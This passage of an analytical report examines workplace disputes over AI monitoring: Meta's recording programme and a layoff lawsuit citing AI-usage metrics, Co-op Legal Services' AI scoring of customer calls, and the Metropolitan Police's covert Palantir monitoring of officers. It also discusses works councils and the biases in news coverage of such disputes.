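The order of events suggests that the data exposure, more than the staff protest, led Meta to suspend the recording. Meta responded to a petition with more than 1,600 signatures by allowing half-hour pauses, and kept recording for over two weeks. It stopped when it learned of the exposure, citing its investigation. Some later news stories credit the protest instead, including *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which attributes the suspension to a staff backlash over privacy. The protest may still have made the exposure harder to play down, and it probably helps explain why Meta now talks about voluntary participation.

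None of these steps let employees see their own recordings, and Meta decided every question itself. US staff could challenge the monitoring as a group only through the petition, and Meta had no duty to reply.

### Layoffs and token counts

Soon after Meta gave its assurance about performance management, 26 employees sued the company in California over the layoff of about 8,000 people, according to *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims* (Starr, 2026). All 26 plaintiffs in *Does 1-26 v. Meta Platforms Inc.*, filed on 13 July 2026, had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability.

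Twenty-six Meta workers allege in a lawsuit that the company used AI systems to choose whom to dismiss, and that its choices fell disproportionately on people who had taken medical, parental or family leave. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026) lists the data they say Meta used, including records of keystrokes and activity, dashboards of AI token use, and performance rankings that software helped to produce. The complaint also names Metamate, an AI assistant, and "second-brain" agents that employees had trained, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026).

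The news reports on the lawsuit do not trace the keystroke data to Meta's Model Capability Initiative, so the allegations do not prove that Meta broke its promise about that programme. One of the alleged tools is a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, which may come from other software. Meta also announced the programme only weeks before it began the layoffs.

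The allegation about token use comes closest to a dispute over agent monitoring, because a worker who runs agents all day uses far more tokens than one who occasionally asks a chatbot a question. The law firm Holland & Hart describes one plaintiff's claim that her AI adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated her absence as a gap instead of excluding those weeks.

Suppose two colleagues each use ten million tokens a week, but one takes twelve weeks of leave over a 26-week period. Her total is 140 million tokens, 46% less than her colleague's 260 million, though they worked in the same way whenever both were there. Dividing each total by the weeks worked would remove the difference. It would not help someone whose disability slows her down while she is at work, which is also part of the lawsuit.

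Even a corrected count would be a poor basis for deciding which workers to keep. It measures what a worker spends on AI, which is easy to inflate. Meta employees had already inflated theirs by leaving agents running to climb an unofficial ranking of token use. Workers elsewhere also complain of pressure to use AI. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that staff had to do more work while using a tool that "doesn't work to do that work". The union is asking Google to end its quotas for performance ratings.

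Meta denies the lawsuit's central claim. It says that people made all the layoff decisions and that it did not base dismissals or performance reviews on AI usage (Wiessner, 2026, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*). Meta also says it used documented, neutral criteria, according to Holland & Hart.

On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs, which began five days later. He found that the workers, who had cited losses including health insurance, leave and company shares, had not shown "irreparable harm", meaning harm that money cannot later repair (Carrier Management, 2026). According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he did find "serious questions going to the merits" of their claims and left open the possibility of an order protecting workers on visas that Meta sponsors.

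The workers' main problem was a lack of evidence. Orrick said "they were not in the rooms where it happened" and considered himself bound to accept Meta's account because they had nothing to rebut it with. Their lawyers said Meta held "virtually all the relevant information" and publicly asked current and former employees to come forward. Ines would have the same problem if her manager said he had never looked at the forty flags, although in the EU she could at least request her own data and ask when someone had opened the flags.

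Most of the dispute has since moved into private arbitration. Like a majority of US workers, the plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes this way, without a jury or class action. Meta argued in August that the plaintiffs could get everything they wanted in the individual arbitrations they had already filed, and that an order to keep them employed would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get such an order (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). He thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

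An audit could compare how often Meta dismissed people who had taken leave with how often it dismissed others in similar jobs. The 26 plaintiffs' cases are not enough for this comparison, since they make up about 0.3% of the layoffs. A higher rate among people who had taken leave would support the claim of discrimination, but it would not show that software was the cause, because managers acting alone may also favour people they have seen recently. To test that, the audit would need to establish which dashboards the decision-makers opened and which figures they relied on.

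Other Meta employees might not hear what it found. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers and has no part in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". One of the few public cases over AI in employment is against Workday, which sells personnel software. The plaintiffs say its software rejected job applicants because of their race, age or disability, which Workday denies. They can sue in open court because job applicants have no arbitration agreement with Workday.

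### Fifty marks for every call

Employees of Co-op Legal Services in Britain know that an AI system evaluates their work, but they dispute how much of it the system should judge. The company advises people on wills, estates and probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's affairs. In October 2026 the Guardian reported that the company used an OpenAI model to record, analyse and score its staff's customer calls.

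The model checks more than 50 aspects of each call. According to N1's *Promatraju vas. Bilježe apsolutno svaku riječ*, a Croatian retelling of the Guardian's report, each call gets a percentage score, and managers see whether the employee met each criterion. Managers use the results to analyse staff performance and, in part, to find ways to increase sales. The system covers dozens of employees and had been running for about two months.

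Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) quotes an anonymous employee who objected that the software monitors "absolutely every word that you say", which the employee said was "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". Some callers have recently lost a relative, so a good adviser may need to leave the script.

Co-op rejected the criticism. Caoilionn Hurley, the managing director responsible, said AI made it possible to review every conversation and so give staff better-informed support and coaching. The company also said the tool does not make decisions. But a manager can still rely almost entirely on its scores.

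Co-op has a reasonable point about sampling. If a supervisor listens to five of an adviser's two hundred monthly calls, one bad call makes up a fifth of the evidence. Scoring all two hundred removes that luck, but it cannot correct a mistake the software makes repeatedly, such as counting a long silence with a grieving caller as a failure. Small errors also add up over so many criteria. If the model marked each of 50 criteria wrongly 2% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 64% of faultless calls would receive at least one fail.

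Hurley's statement describes coaching but no procedure for disputing a score. At some other British call centres, employees can ask a manager to review a call that scored badly, while at others a review is hard to get, according to Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*. The article reports a survey of more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres.

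Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge scores and managers could correct mistakes, though those call centres may also be better employers in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. The representatives said that scores for a call's emotional tone affected up to 40% of variable pay. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so even those who wanted to help might not be able to explain a drop.

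The week before, the Guardian had reported that teachers at Multiverse, a British company that provides AI training, found its blanket AI monitoring of their online classes "remorseless" and "unnerving". Multiverse replied that it used AI to improve the experience of learners and clients.

### Secret monitoring, and terms settled beforehand

London's Metropolitan Police told its officers much less than Co-op told its advisers. It secretly used Palantir's AI software to monitor their movements, communications and access to data. Sampson's *Police use of AI ‘outrageous and unforgivable privacy invasion’* reports that the monitoring led to almost 600 cases, that 100 officers were under investigation for gross misconduct, and that the software had flagged another 30 for suspicious behaviour. The general secretary of the officers' staff association called it "an outrageous and unforgivable invasion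 of privacy".

This is the best argument for monitoring in any of these disputes, because police officers have unusual powers. But the force could have told officers about the monitoring while keeping its detection rules secret. The reported numbers also do not show how many of the 600 cases were false alarms. Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, expects such tools to spread to less serious matters, such as checking whether someone is really ill.

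The staff association could object only after the monitoring had begun. Representatives in the British call centres similarly complained that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the AI, and gave them little say over its consequences for pay or discipline. By then the employer has paid for the software and trained its managers, so accepting even a good objection is expensive.

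Deutsche Telekom's works councils used their legal right to agree terms to obtain a ban on using digital monitoring data to discipline individuals. A ban like this would address much of the Co-op employee's complaint, because a low score could lead to coaching but not to a warning. It would also have let the Meta plaintiffs argue that the company broke an agreement, which is simpler to prove than how its software ranked them. They would still have needed evidence of what the managers looked at.

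An employer can refuse to deal with staff as a group if they have neither a union nor a works council. In April, more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a joint letter asking for better severance. They claim that the company used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. Oracle said it would accept only individual letters, and those also achieved nothing. An organiser told Bansal that requests went through a ticketing portal and that anonymous personnel staff replied without explaining their answers: "You don't know who you're talking to that can actually make a decision."

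### Disputes that never reach the news

Reporters hear about disputes when somebody complains to them, and Meta's staff were unusually well placed to do so. Meta is famous, its employees can compare notes on internal platforms, and several news organisations cover it daily. Staff at an insurer with 40 claims handlers have none of these advantages, and few readers would be interested in a story about its one-minute timer.

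Workers' silence is also hard to interpret at companies whose disputes do make the news. Meta had about 80,000 employees worldwide in the spring, so the 1,800 people who signed the petition were a little over 2% of them. The share among the US staff whom Meta recorded must have been higher, assuming that most signatories worked in the US. The others may have approved of the programme, not cared, or decided that the weeks around a mass layoff were a bad time to sign a petition. At Co-op, dozens of people work under the scoring system, and very few have complained publicly. The rest may like the coaching, or dislike the system but need the job.

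Successful negotiations are even less visible. If Ines's works council persuaded her employer to drop the timer before the monitor went live, nobody would have a grievance to take to a journalist, and the agreement would probably stay unpublished. An employer that drops a plan after staff object informally leaves even less of a record. A collection of news reports therefore makes conflict look like the normal result of AI monitoring and late objections look like the normal way for workers to respond.

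Researchers could correct some of this by selecting workplaces based on the software they use instead of whether anyone complained. A vendor's customer list, or a sample of companies that run AI agents, would include workplaces where staff agreed to the monitoring or put up with it. Researchers could then ask each works council or union what it had changed before the monitoring began, and ask staff without representatives whether they had wanted to object.
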